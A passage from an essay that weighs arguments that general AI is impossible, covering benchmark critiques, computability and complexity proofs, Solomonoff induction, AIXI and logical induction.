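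Jaeger could answer that the model still depends on somebody else's description of the object. That is a serious limitation if the description omits the property that matters, such as a sharp edge. The remedy is to let the system examine the object through cameras and touch sensors. Its sensors would limit what it could detect, just as eyes and hands limit what a person can detect.

### Benchmarks and code

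Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, on which the best models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

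These problems distort the scores in opposite directions. A model that remembers a solution scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a model had struggled with, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

The essay contrasts these scores with results on SWE-bench Pro, a successor designed to limit leaks, on which leading models scored about 23% when it came out in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. The 23% figure was out of date by the time the essay appeared in October 2026, since OpenAI had reported about 56% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

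They do not think flawed benchmarks prove machines incapable, but they predict that better tests will show machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". As evidence, they cite experiments by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning models failed at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles became long enough. But length is a different problem from novelty, and better use of memory can help with length. For example, the small transformer that summarised its progress on Sudoku puzzles completed searches hundreds of times longer than any in its training.

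Open mathematical problems are an unusually clean test of the prediction, because no solution exists to leak into the training data. Taken literally, the prediction failed when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude came out, six weeks after the date on the essay. Software checked the proof, so fluent writing could not have misled a human judge.

A defender could reply that the rules of mathematics do not change while a machine works on a proof, and that the book already accepted that machines could beat people at games such as Go. This reply preserves the claim about open-ended environments, but the defender would have to give up the idea that machines cannot deal with anything new.

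The essay's claims about programming are harder to test. It says that AI-written code has very high error rates and that models fail to account for the structure of the software they change. It says these problems raise maintenance costs and sometimes cause outages, such as Amazon's in March 2026. It gives no error rate for human programmers, who also cause outages, and it accepts in a footnote that language models are very effective at programming if people carefully review their work.

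The Riemann proof is evidence about code too, because it is a very large Lean program whose parts have to fit together. A system that could not handle large structures probably could not have helped to produce it. But Lean rejects every invalid step, whereas nobody has written down everything that an online shop's software must do, so a change can pass all the tests and still cause an outage a month later.

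## Do the recent proofs that general AI is impossible succeed?

Landgrebe and Smith had no theorem of their own, but several other writers have offered mathematical arguments since 2024. Four of these arguments have very different conclusions, partly because each starts from a different definition of general intelligence.

Each argument is worth checking for three problems. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a proof that would also rule them out is wrong unless it identifies something that people have and machines lack. A proof that requires perfection in every case is irrelevant to a system that is only as good as an expert. And a proof that defines general intelligence so that no machine could ever meet the definition assumes its conclusion.

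### Can an algorithm produce anything new?

Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to innovate in some field in a way that unlocks previously unknown functional capabilities. Their theorem is that no algorithm can show a functional capability it lacked at the start. They conclude that AI systems can combine and rearrange the capabilities they have, but cannot be truly creative in science, engineering, art or sport.

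Ada Lovelace raised a similar objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence that machines often surprised him. He thought the objection falsely assumed that a mind which learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He also doubted that anyone could be sure their own original work had not simply grown from what others taught them.

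Turing's reply also applies to the new theorem, because a capability can in one sense be "present" in an algorithm without anyone knowing about it. A short program can print every theorem of Peano arithmetic, so all of those theorems are in that sense present in the program, but mathematicians do not know most of them. Since the definition concerns capabilities that are unknown to a field and the theorem concerns capabilities that are absent from an algorithm, an AI system could meet the definition without violating the theorem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new to mathematics even if it followed from the model's weights, its inputs and the rules of Lean.

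Allowing combinations is an even bigger concession. A NAND gate is a circuit that outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any Boolean circuit out of NAND gates and, by adding memory, a computer. Everything a computer can do is therefore a combination of one very simple capability. Mappouras and Rossides could reply that new combinations do not count as creative, but then many human inventions would not count either. The Wright brothers' aeroplane combined wings, propellers and a petrol engine, all of which already existed.

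If the brain is computable, the theorem also applies to people, and by this definition they lack general intelligence too. People would be exempt only if the brain used a non-computable process, and nobody has found one. The argument therefore fails when applied to humans, and its use of the word "new" comes close to assuming the conclusion.

A related result is true. A program without any input or randomness cannot print a text whose shortest description is much longer than the program, because the program is itself a description of the text. In this sense, a closed system cannot create information. But AI systems are not closed, since they learn from data and can take measurements, so they can acquire information their programmers never had. Even a closed system can work out consequences that nobody had noticed.

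### The infinite choice barrier

Max Schlereth, who posts online as ICBTheory, defines general AI as an algorithm that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. Schlereth argues that an "infinite choice barrier" makes such an algorithm impossible. *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* (ICBTheory, 2025) divides the barrier into parts concerning computability, entropy and complexity.

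The core of the argument is a theorem about computability. It concerns an infinite set of decisions that no program can list in full, and a program that always gives an answer. The theorem is that, for any size of error, the set contains a decision on which the program's answer is at least that far from the best one. Schlereth's proof uses Rice's theorem. Being close to the best answer on every decision is a property of the function a program computes, so no program can check, for every program, whether that program has the property. Schlereth concludes that no program has it.

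That does not follow. Rice's theorem also implies that no program can check, for every program, whether it adds one to its input, but many programs do add one. The theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. So to apply it here, Schlereth has to assume that some program comes close to the best answer on every decision, which is the opposite of the conclusion.

A counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. No program can list all the programs that never halt. Suppose each of these programs is a "decision" and the task is to say whether its text has an even number of characters. A simple program gets every case right. For some other tasks, such as the halting problem, every program fails on some cases, but there is no evidence that people can get every case right either.

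Schlereth adds that an algorithm with a finite set of symbols cannot form concepts outside that set, so an AI that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at the idea of relative time. Here Schlereth confuses symbols with concepts. Einstein introduced relative time in the same alphabet other physicists used to write about Newton, and a string of 0s and 1s can encode either theory. Turing's universal machine also shows that a system with fixed rules can follow new ones.

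In the argument from entropy, Schlereth claims that when rare outcomes can be so extreme that the average outcome is infinite, entropy has no definite value, prediction is impossible and learning cannot converge. Entropy measures uncertainty as an average number of bits. An old gambling puzzle is a counterexample. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The average prize is infinite, because each possible number of tosses contributes a dollar to it (½ × $2, ¼ × $4 and so on). But the entropy of the prize is exactly two bits, and anyone who watched a few hundred games would learn that about three-quarters of the prizes are $2 or $4.

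Schlereth presented the entropy paper on the forum Hacker News in June 2025. One reader objected that treating a change of conceptual frame as a rise in entropy was a metaphor, not a theorem. Schlereth replied that the paper extends the mathematics of entropy to meanings, where the set of symbols is unstable, and that it includes formal proofs in the style of Coq, a proof checker. But a proof checker verifies only that conclusions follow from assumptions, and the reader was questioning whether the assumptions had anything to do with AI.

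Another reader thought the argument resembled the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. People cannot learn arbitrary problems either. In one of the paper's examples, an AI faced with an awkward personal question keeps weighing honesty against tact and affection and never answers. The same reader objected that ChatGPT just gives an answer.

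A reader raised the most obvious objection, that they felt generally intelligent and so doubted that general intelligence was impossible. Schlereth replied that people are not purely algorithmic and that there obviously seems to be more to them. Someone else asked for scientific evidence. The contrast between people and machines depends entirely on the premise that people are not purely algorithmic, and none of the theorems supports it. Schlereth's July 2025 post even describes general intelligence itself, "especially AGI", as impossible under certain conditions, a claim that would seem to cover people too.

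That post also claims that most of what people care about cannot be compressed, meaning that the shortest description of a problem is the problem itself. This is true of most strings of bits. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But random strings are a poor guide to the data people work with. Ordinary software can shrink a long English text to less than half its size, because the text is full of patterns. Schlereth is right that nobody can generalise from data that has no patterns, but this limits people as much as machines.

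### Accuracy, trust and self-reference

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a more limited result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, and their main argument is sound. They consider systems that can answer a question or say "don't know". Such a system can have at most two of the following properties.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Every answer the system gives is correct. If it works partly at random, every answer it has any chance of giving is correct. It may always say "don't know". |
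| Trusted | Some group of people assume that the system is accurate. Their reasons do not matter. |
| Human-level | The system has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. |

Accuracy is a property of a system and does not depend on whether its users trust it. They may distrust an accurate system because they cannot confirm its accuracy, or trust an inaccurate one because their tests missed its errors.

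The proof is easiest to follow for a system A that has no randomness and always replies within a time limit. A programmer writes a program P that asks A whether P halts. P loops forever if A replies "halts", and halts if A gives any other reply. An accurate A therefore never replies "halts", so P halts. "Does not halt" would also be wrong, which leaves A with only "don't know". But anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this way that P halts, and so solve a problem that A cannot.

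The argument resembles Penrose's, but Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not claiming that people outdo every machine. They treat the belief that A is accurate as an assumption, whereas Lucas's and Penrose's arguments require people to know that the machine is consistent or sound. Engineers could train a new system to handle P, but somebody could write a similar program about the new system.

The proof depends on the prover being outside the system, and another machine can be outside it too. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could give the same proof. It would not need that assumption if it could run P for slightly longer than A's time limit, because it would see P stop.

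People have the same kind of blind spot, so if it counts against machine intelligence, it also counts against human intelligence. Suppose somebody asks a mathematician who never makes a mistake, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so she has to stay silent. Anyone who trusts her can work out that the correct answer is "no".

The definition of human-level reasoning also requires the system to match every proof that any person can give, so the system is disqualified if it fails on a single program written to defeat it. No individual mathematician could meet that standard. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. However, the conflict between the three properties has to be proved, so their definitions do not simply assume the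 conclusion.

They also try to relax the accuracy requirement. In this version, if a system replies "halts" with probability *p*, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*. A programmer can write a program that asks the system many times whether the program itself will halt, then loops forever if more than half the replies are "halts" and stops if fewer than half are. The program nearly always does the opposite of what the replies suggest, so a system that meets the requirement can never reply "halts", even though the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

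Panigrahy and Sharan require the system to be roughly right about each program, which is stricter than calibration in the usual sense. A weather forecaster is well calibrated in that sense if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast is 70%, and may still be badly wrong about a particular day. Similarly, a system that made a few large errors among millions of good predictions could be well calibrated but would fail Panigrahy and Sharan's test.

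Another version of the theorem applies to finite problems. A program describes a network of about *T* points, and the task is to tell whether a path leads from one point to another. An accurate system that runs for slightly fewer than *T* steps has to answer "don't know" for some such network, although there is a short proof that no path exists. The problem is still computable, since a system with a little more time could search the whole network.

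The theorem matters in practice to people who want AI to check software. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to any property covered by Rice's theorem, such as whether a program ever enters a state that its users have defined as harmful. A checker that never makes a mistake must return "don't know" for some programs, including some that its users can prove harmless by assuming the checker is accurate. Despite this limit, a checker could be extremely useful, and people could use a second method for the programs it leaves undecided.

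### Learning to behave like a person

The remaining argument, from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), accepts that human cognition is a form of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable. If they are right, general AI could be possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

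They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of situations and of what people do in them. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance. If 25 of the 100 possible behaviours in a situation are human-like, for example, a random choice is human-like 25% of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin that may shrink, though not too quickly, as situations become more complex. The method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

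According to the theorem, no method can reliably meet even this very low standard in a reasonable time as situations become more complex. Like most results of this kind, the theorem assumes that certain well-studied problems have no fast solution, which is widely believed but unproved. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Consider a source of examples, each consisting of a string of bits and a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.
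2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable.
3. Suppose that a fast method for learning human behaviour exists. Run it on these examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, and test the resulting program on new examples.
4. If the program does better than chance, a good program evidently exists. If the method keeps failing, there is none. The method would therefore quickly tell the two cases apart, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

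The mistake is in step 3. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method could work well on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's examples. The proof requires a method that works on any examples a fast program could generate, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method is likely to do that. Human behaviour is much more regular. For instance, people playing chess nearly always follow the rules, and the photographs people look at have a lot of structure.

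Guerzhoy argues that the reasoning must contain an error by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same reasoning would then prove that no system can learn to classify the photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The reasoning would even prove that no system can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so their behaviour must include patterns too hard to learn. For example, someone might calculate a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples of inputs and outputs do not reveal the rule. Guerzhoy replies that people's working memory is limited, so they would do the calculation on paper. If the data include their working, learning may become much easier. If the training data also include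 Python code for the algorithm, the task is probably tractable. Removing the working and the code would make the problem artificial, like asking a system to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

Any proof would also have to account for a method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn easily from photographs because their structure suits photographs. Children need only a few years of examples to learn to talk much like the people around them, presumably because evolution has given them suitable biases. If learning human behaviour were intractable for every method, children could not do it either. Engineers may never find biases as good as a child's, but nobody has proved that they won't.

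Van Rooij and colleagues expect their theorem to seem at odds with people's experience of impressive AI systems. They reply that the systems' resemblance to people disappears under rigorous testing, and that the systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. This reply is hard to accept, because language models give sensible answers to questions most of the time and a random string of characters almost never does, so the models do far better than chance. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows with complexity and does not give the time needed for situations of any particular size, so it cannot support their prediction that AI made in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind.

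Their definition also concerns resemblance to people, which is different from general intelligence in the sense of reaching goals across many kinds of task. A system that proved theorems no person could prove would behave unlike a person, and a superintelligence would behave unlike a person on nearly every task. Even a correct proof that machines cannot learn to imitate people would leave open whether they could match or exceed people's abilities. The definition does not assume the conclusion, and it sets a standard far below perfection, but the theorem is about a different problem from the one AI developers are trying to solve.

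Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something can be possible in principle but infeasible in practice, and that nobody has proved that machine learning will lead to general AI. But they also argue that anyone who calls general AI inevitable must have a tractable method that provably finds such a system. Few predictions about technology could meet that standard, and developers usually base theirs on past progress. Guerzhoy regards it as an open question whether human-like behaviour can be learned.

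## Why is the ideal reasoner of theory uncomputable, and does that matter?

In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no computable method can learn to predict every computable pattern, which puts a kind of perfect intelligence beyond every Turing machine. Solomonoff induction, a reasoner defined in theory, can learn to predict them all, so it is uncomputable, and so is AIXI, an ideal agent based on it. How much this matters depends on how close a computable system can get to them.

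### A sequence that defeats its predictor

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence of 0s and 1s on which it is never right. The predictor is a program that reads all the earlier bits and guesses the next. Anyone with a copy of it can construct the sequence by running it, writing down the opposite of its guess, giving it that bit to read, and repeating. If its first three guesses are 0, 0 and 1, the sequence starts 1, 1, 0. The sequence is computable because a slightly longer program can produce it by running the predictor and flipping each guess.

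Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for learning from evidence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents the argument as a conflict between two requirements for such a rule: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. The argument also covers predictors that give probabilities. Each bit of the sequence is one the predictor considered at most 50% likely, so the predictor's probabilities never approach the truth.

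Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that every computable predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than the predictor itself, since the program that generates the sequence needs only a few extra instructions. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must therefore be at least about *n* bits long. Legg also proved that a predictor of roughly that length exists for every *n*, given unlimited time and data. So no level of complexity is beyond all computable predictors, although each one fails on some sequences.

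The same applies to people, if brains are computable. A defeating sequence is a practical danger only when an adversary uses a copy or good model of the predictor against it. The weather is not an adversary, but a fraudster with a copy of a bank's detection software could test one trick after another until the software missed one.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, published a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), which applies the idea to hypotheses from language models, gives the standard formula for the probability of a string of bits *x*:

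*P*(*x*) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾

The sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and *l*(*p*) is the program's length in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is *P*(*x*1)/*P*(*x*), where *x*1 is the string *x* followed by a 1.

A 10-bit program therefore starts out 1,024 times likelier than a 20-bit one. Suppose the shorter program treats every observation as a coin flip, while the longer one predicts each observation with certainty. Each time the longer program is right, the shorter one's advantage halves. It is 32 to 1 after five correct predictions and gone after ten. After twenty, the longer program is 1,024 times likelier. A single wrong prediction would reduce the longer program's probability to zero.

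The method works well because any computable source of the data is one of its hypotheses. If the source has a *k*-bit program, its starting weight is about 2⁻ᵏ, so the mixture of all hypotheses always gives the data at least about 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that the source does. Theorists often score predictions by log loss, which is one bit if the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of ½, two bits for ¼, and so on. Solomonoff induction's total log loss is at most about *k* bits more than that of a predictor using the true source's probabilities from the start, however long the sequence is.

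*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (Özkural, 2011) gives a similar bound. The expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most about *k* × 0.35, or about 7 for a 20-bit source. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of errors of at least 0.1 is no more than about 700, however many predictions the method makes.

Putnam's argument implies that no program can do this. To calculate *P*(*x*) from the formula, a computer would have to know which programs will eventually print *x*. Some may run for a very long time before printing anything, and telling these apart from programs that will never print *x* is a form of the halting problem.

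A computer can still run all the programs side by side and add each one's weight when its output matches the data. The total rises towards *P*(*x*), but, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes, nobody knows how close it is at any point. The probability of the next bit is a ratio of two such totals, so estimates of it can fall as well as rise. They still converge on the right value, which makes the probability limit-computable, like the final labels of the program that guesses which programs halt in the discussion of Gödel's theorem.

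Anyone using these estimates must decide when to stop calculating. Sterkenburg points out that if they follow a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. A machine with a halting oracle could calculate Solomonoff's probabilities, but it would not be a perfect predictor either, because another machine with the same oracle could produce a sequence that defeats it.

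### AIXI

Solomonoff induction only predicts. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent called AIXI, which also acts. At each step AIXI chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are computable environments, which are programs that take in actions and produce observations and rewards. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight and updates the weights as observations arrive. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan and takes the first step of the best one. Later rewards usually count for less, which keeps the total finite.

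Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, used another version of the contrary sequence to prove that AIXI is uncomputable. Their environment gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, but gives full reward forever once the agent does anything else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so AIXI would give it some positive weight *w*. As AIXI kept acting without reward, the reward it expected from continuing would fall below *w*, while the expected reward from doing something else would be at least *w*. AIXI would therefore choose a different action from the one it chooses, which is a contradiction.

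They also worked out how far each ideal is from being computable.

| What a computer has to find | How close an ordinary computer can get |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's probability for a whole string | it can approach the answer from below |
| Solomonoff's probability for the next bit | its estimates settle eventually, but may rise and fall first |
| an action almost as good as AIXI's best, if all rewards count | its choice settles eventually |
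| AIXI's best action under the original definition, with an unlimited future | in some versions, no procedure settles on the answer |

AIXI's exact choice is harder for two reasons. When two actions seem equally good, it may be impossible to tell whether one is very slightly better. The original definition also counts rewards only in futures that never end, and no computer can check in general whether an environment goes on forever. Leike and Hutter removed both difficulties by accepting actions within a small margin of the best and counting rewards even if the environment later stops. They think an ideal must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research.

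AIXI also cannot model a world that contains AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work has addressed this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a version of AIXI whose hypotheses can include other agents of the same kind.

### What the ideal reasoner assumes

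Solomonoff induction needs a prior even when it has no data. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language determines which hypotheses count as simple. The law of gravity might take 200 bits in one language and be a single built-in command in another.

The usual defence is that any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other using an interpreter, a program of fixed length. Changing the language therefore changes the length of the shortest program for any data by at most a constant. This constant hardly matters with unlimited data. But if the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, two versions of Solomonoff induction can start with weights that differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and they may disagree about all of a reasoner's first few hundred observations.

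*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that defenders of the method cannot meet the two main objections to it at once. They reply to the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary by saying that different languages lead to the same predictions in the long run, and to the objection that the method is uncomputable by saying that computers can approximate it. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal, so different approximations may never agree.

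A bad choice of language can do AIXI permanent damage. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to construct a language that can lock AIXI into any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. In that case, a very short program in the language describes a world that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but never rewards it again if it acts. AIXI will then do nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from that. It never discovers its mistake, because a normal world would look the same to an agent that did nothing. Solomonoff induction avoids this trap because its data do not depend on its actions.

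A small bias is enough. If the language makes all ordinary hypotheses about ten bits longer than the threatening one, AIXI will obey as long as it expects more than about a thousandth of the maximum reward. In a game that rewards guessing bits correctly, such a prior could make AIXI guess right only a third of the time, worse than tossing a coin.

This also undermines a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its average reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the test use the same language, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if they use different ones. In some languages, an agent that does nothing gets close to the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but nobody has found a generally accepted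 definition of a natural one.

Making the agent explore more can help. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be dangerous if some mistakes are irreversible. If an agent's first action leads permanently either to full reward or to none, later learning will not help. Hutter therefore accepts in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his overview of the theory, that no universal agent can always end up doing as well as one that knew its environment from the beginning.

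### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems quantify how badly a learner does if it favours no pattern over any other. Suppose there are four objects, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen three of the labels. Two labellings of the four objects fit what it has seen, and if both are equally likely, any guess about the last label has a 50% chance of being right. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves more generally that if all labellings are equally likely, every learning method has an expected error of (*m* − 1)/*m* on objects it has not seen, where *m* is the number of possible labels. With ten possible labels, even a sophisticated method has an expected error of 90% on those objects, the same as random guessing.

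But giving every labelling the same probability is a strong assumption. Nearly all long strings of labels have no pattern, so it means expecting the world to be almost pure noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a preference for simple labellings is enough to learn from data that are in fact simple. The No Free Lunch theorems therefore rule out a learner that is best in all possible worlds, but one learner can still be far better than another in the actual world. A learner still cannot tell without data whether the actual world is simple.

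*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives Solomonoff induction an oracle that represents the information available to the learner. It proves that another predictor can do better on a set of data only to the extent that the predictor already contains information about those data, which gives a precise meaning to having a head start. But somebody still has to choose what the oracle represents, and that choice affects the predictions in much the same way as the choice of language.

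### Computable substitutes

The simplest way to make Solomonoff's method computable is to limit how long each program can run. Leonid Levin devised an efficient search that does this by dividing the available time among programs according to their starting weights. If a *k*-bit program solves the problem in *t* steps, the search takes at most about 2ᵏ × 2*t* steps. Özkural notes that for a 400-bit solution this is on the order of 2⁴⁰⁰ times the solution's running time, and a search that long is impossible in the observable universe.

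Reusing earlier solutions can greatly reduce computing time. Özkural's system solved six simple programming problems in 245 seconds when it updated its prior after each one, and in 7,150 seconds when it did not. For example, it reused the idea of squaring to find a program for the fourth power of a number.

Hutter designed a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits that choose each action within *t* steps. Each program also estimates its future reward, and AIXItl looks for a proof that the program never overestimates it. It then follows the verified program with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, AIXItl is therefore at least as good as every program it can verify within these limits, but each decision takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps. Because AIXItl needs proofs, a "Gödel prior" described in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*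 (2016) stops it from taking any action.

The ideal reasoner is also unrealistic because it must know the consequences of its beliefs without working them out. In ordinary probability theory, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The axioms of arithmetic then imply this, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem with a computable method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

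*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A separate process slowly publishes theorems. The prices must not allow any trading strategy that runs in polynomial time to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper explains that this leads to good reasoning because, if the prices kept missing a pattern that an efficient program could detect, a trader using that program would get rich.

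The algorithm goes through a list of all such traders and gives each one a budget. Every day it combines the orders of a growing number of them, with less weight on those further down the list. It then searches for prices that limit how much the combined orders could gain, whichever statements turn out to be true. The limit is half a dollar on the first day and halves each day after that, so the total gain never exceeds $1.

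The method eventually gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if no efficient program can predict the digits. With unlimited time, its beliefs become logically consistent and are at least as good as Solomonoff's prior in a precise sense. This is consistent with Putnam's result because it describes the limit the beliefs approach, not the beliefs on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no program can calculate how long to wait for the beliefs to become accurate, and they call the algorithm impractical.

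Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, regard training a large language model on varied data as a more practical approximation to universal prediction, within limited resources. Training a model to predict text means reducing its log loss, the same measure on which Solomonoff induction does so well. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding planning. The group thinks this gives some reason to expect current methods to achieve a great deal, but calls the argument incomplete. Models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

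Sterkenburg is sceptical of such comparisons because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of language and time limit. Calling a language model an approximation therefore tells us little. Chris Mingard and colleagues provided more informative evidence in 2025, when they reported that neural networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, with simplicity measured by a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg accepts that this may help explain why networks learn well from real data. But the finding is evidence of one particular bias, which will suit only some kinds of data.

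### How much the gap matters

A computable agent can get as close as anyone likes to AIXI's score, though none can equal it. In Leike and Hutter's proof, the agent stores a table of AIXI's responses to every possible history for a certain number of steps, and after that it can do anything. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, everything after the first 1,000 steps contributes less than 0.005% of the maximum score. Nobody could compile the table, but the proof only requires that it exist.

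Chess illustrates how little a perfect standard may matter in practice. A computer could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game, but there are far too many to examine. Chess programs still beat every human player. Unlike perfect chess, perfect prediction is uncomputable, but a system can be far better than people at either without being perfect.

The ideal gas is a less favourable comparison. Unlike real molecules, its molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, but the ideal gas law still predicts the pressure of ordinary air very accurately. Physicists also know when the law becomes unreliable and how to correct it. Solomonoff induction has no equivalent, because nobody can calculate in general how far a prediction is from the ideal one. Sterkenburg adds that the theory does not show which approximations will do better in the short term. Genewein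 and colleagues partly agree. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not provide a design for a modern engine, and value AIXI mainly as an upper limit on intelligence.

People don't come close to universal prediction either. A good pseudorandom generator, for example, is a short program that turns a secret 128-bit number into a long string of bits that look random. Solomonoff induction would soon predict the string almost perfectly, because the generator and its secret number together make up a short program. No person or practical computer can do this. But the task doesn't require anything uncomputable, since a program that included the generator could try all 2¹²⁸ secret numbers, although this would take about 10²² years at a billion a second.

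## How much could a perfect reasoner infer from three frames of a falling apple?

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagined a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a falling apple through a webcam. Such a mind gives every hypothesis a weight and adjusts the weights exactly as probability theory requires. He wrote that by the third frame it would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He thought it might guess the theory from one frame if the picture showed a bent blade of grass.

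Yudkowsky's claim could mean only that general relativity would be somewhere on the reasoner's list of theories, or it could mean that the frames would give the reasoner grounds for believing it. A computational physicist who posts as titotal argued against the stronger reading in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would put Newton's law of gravitation near the top of the list, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. That is more than Yudkowsky wrote, but many readers had understood him that way. The stronger reading is also the one that matters in practice because, as titotal remarks, a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without deducing anything.

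### What the apple's motion shows

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre of the scene. An apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second and 22 by the third. It therefore moves 11 millimetres further in the second interval than in the first, which gives an estimate of its acceleration. If software can locate the apple to within a tenth of a pixel, the estimate is accurate to about 2%.

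Three frames give only this one estimate. They cannot test whether the acceleration is constant, because a path with constant acceleration can be drawn through any three positions. That test needs at least a fourth frame. The estimate is in pixels per frame per frame, and converting it to metres and seconds requires the apple's size and the frame rate. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* (2012), a forum repost, includes a summary with the more modest claim that one or two frames would reveal principles like Galileo's law of constant acceleration. But two sharp frames give only a speed.

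Newton's law is much more general than Galileo's, because it describes an attraction between all masses that falls off as the square of the distance. To confirm this from a falling apple, the reasoner would have to detect gravity getting stronger as the apple fell. The centre of the Earth is about 6,400 kilometres away, so gravity increases by only about 3 parts in 10 million over a one-metre fall. Relativistic corrections at the Earth's surface are even smaller, about 7 parts in 10 billion. The table shows how far each effect would move the apple by the end of a one-metre fall, which takes just under half a second.

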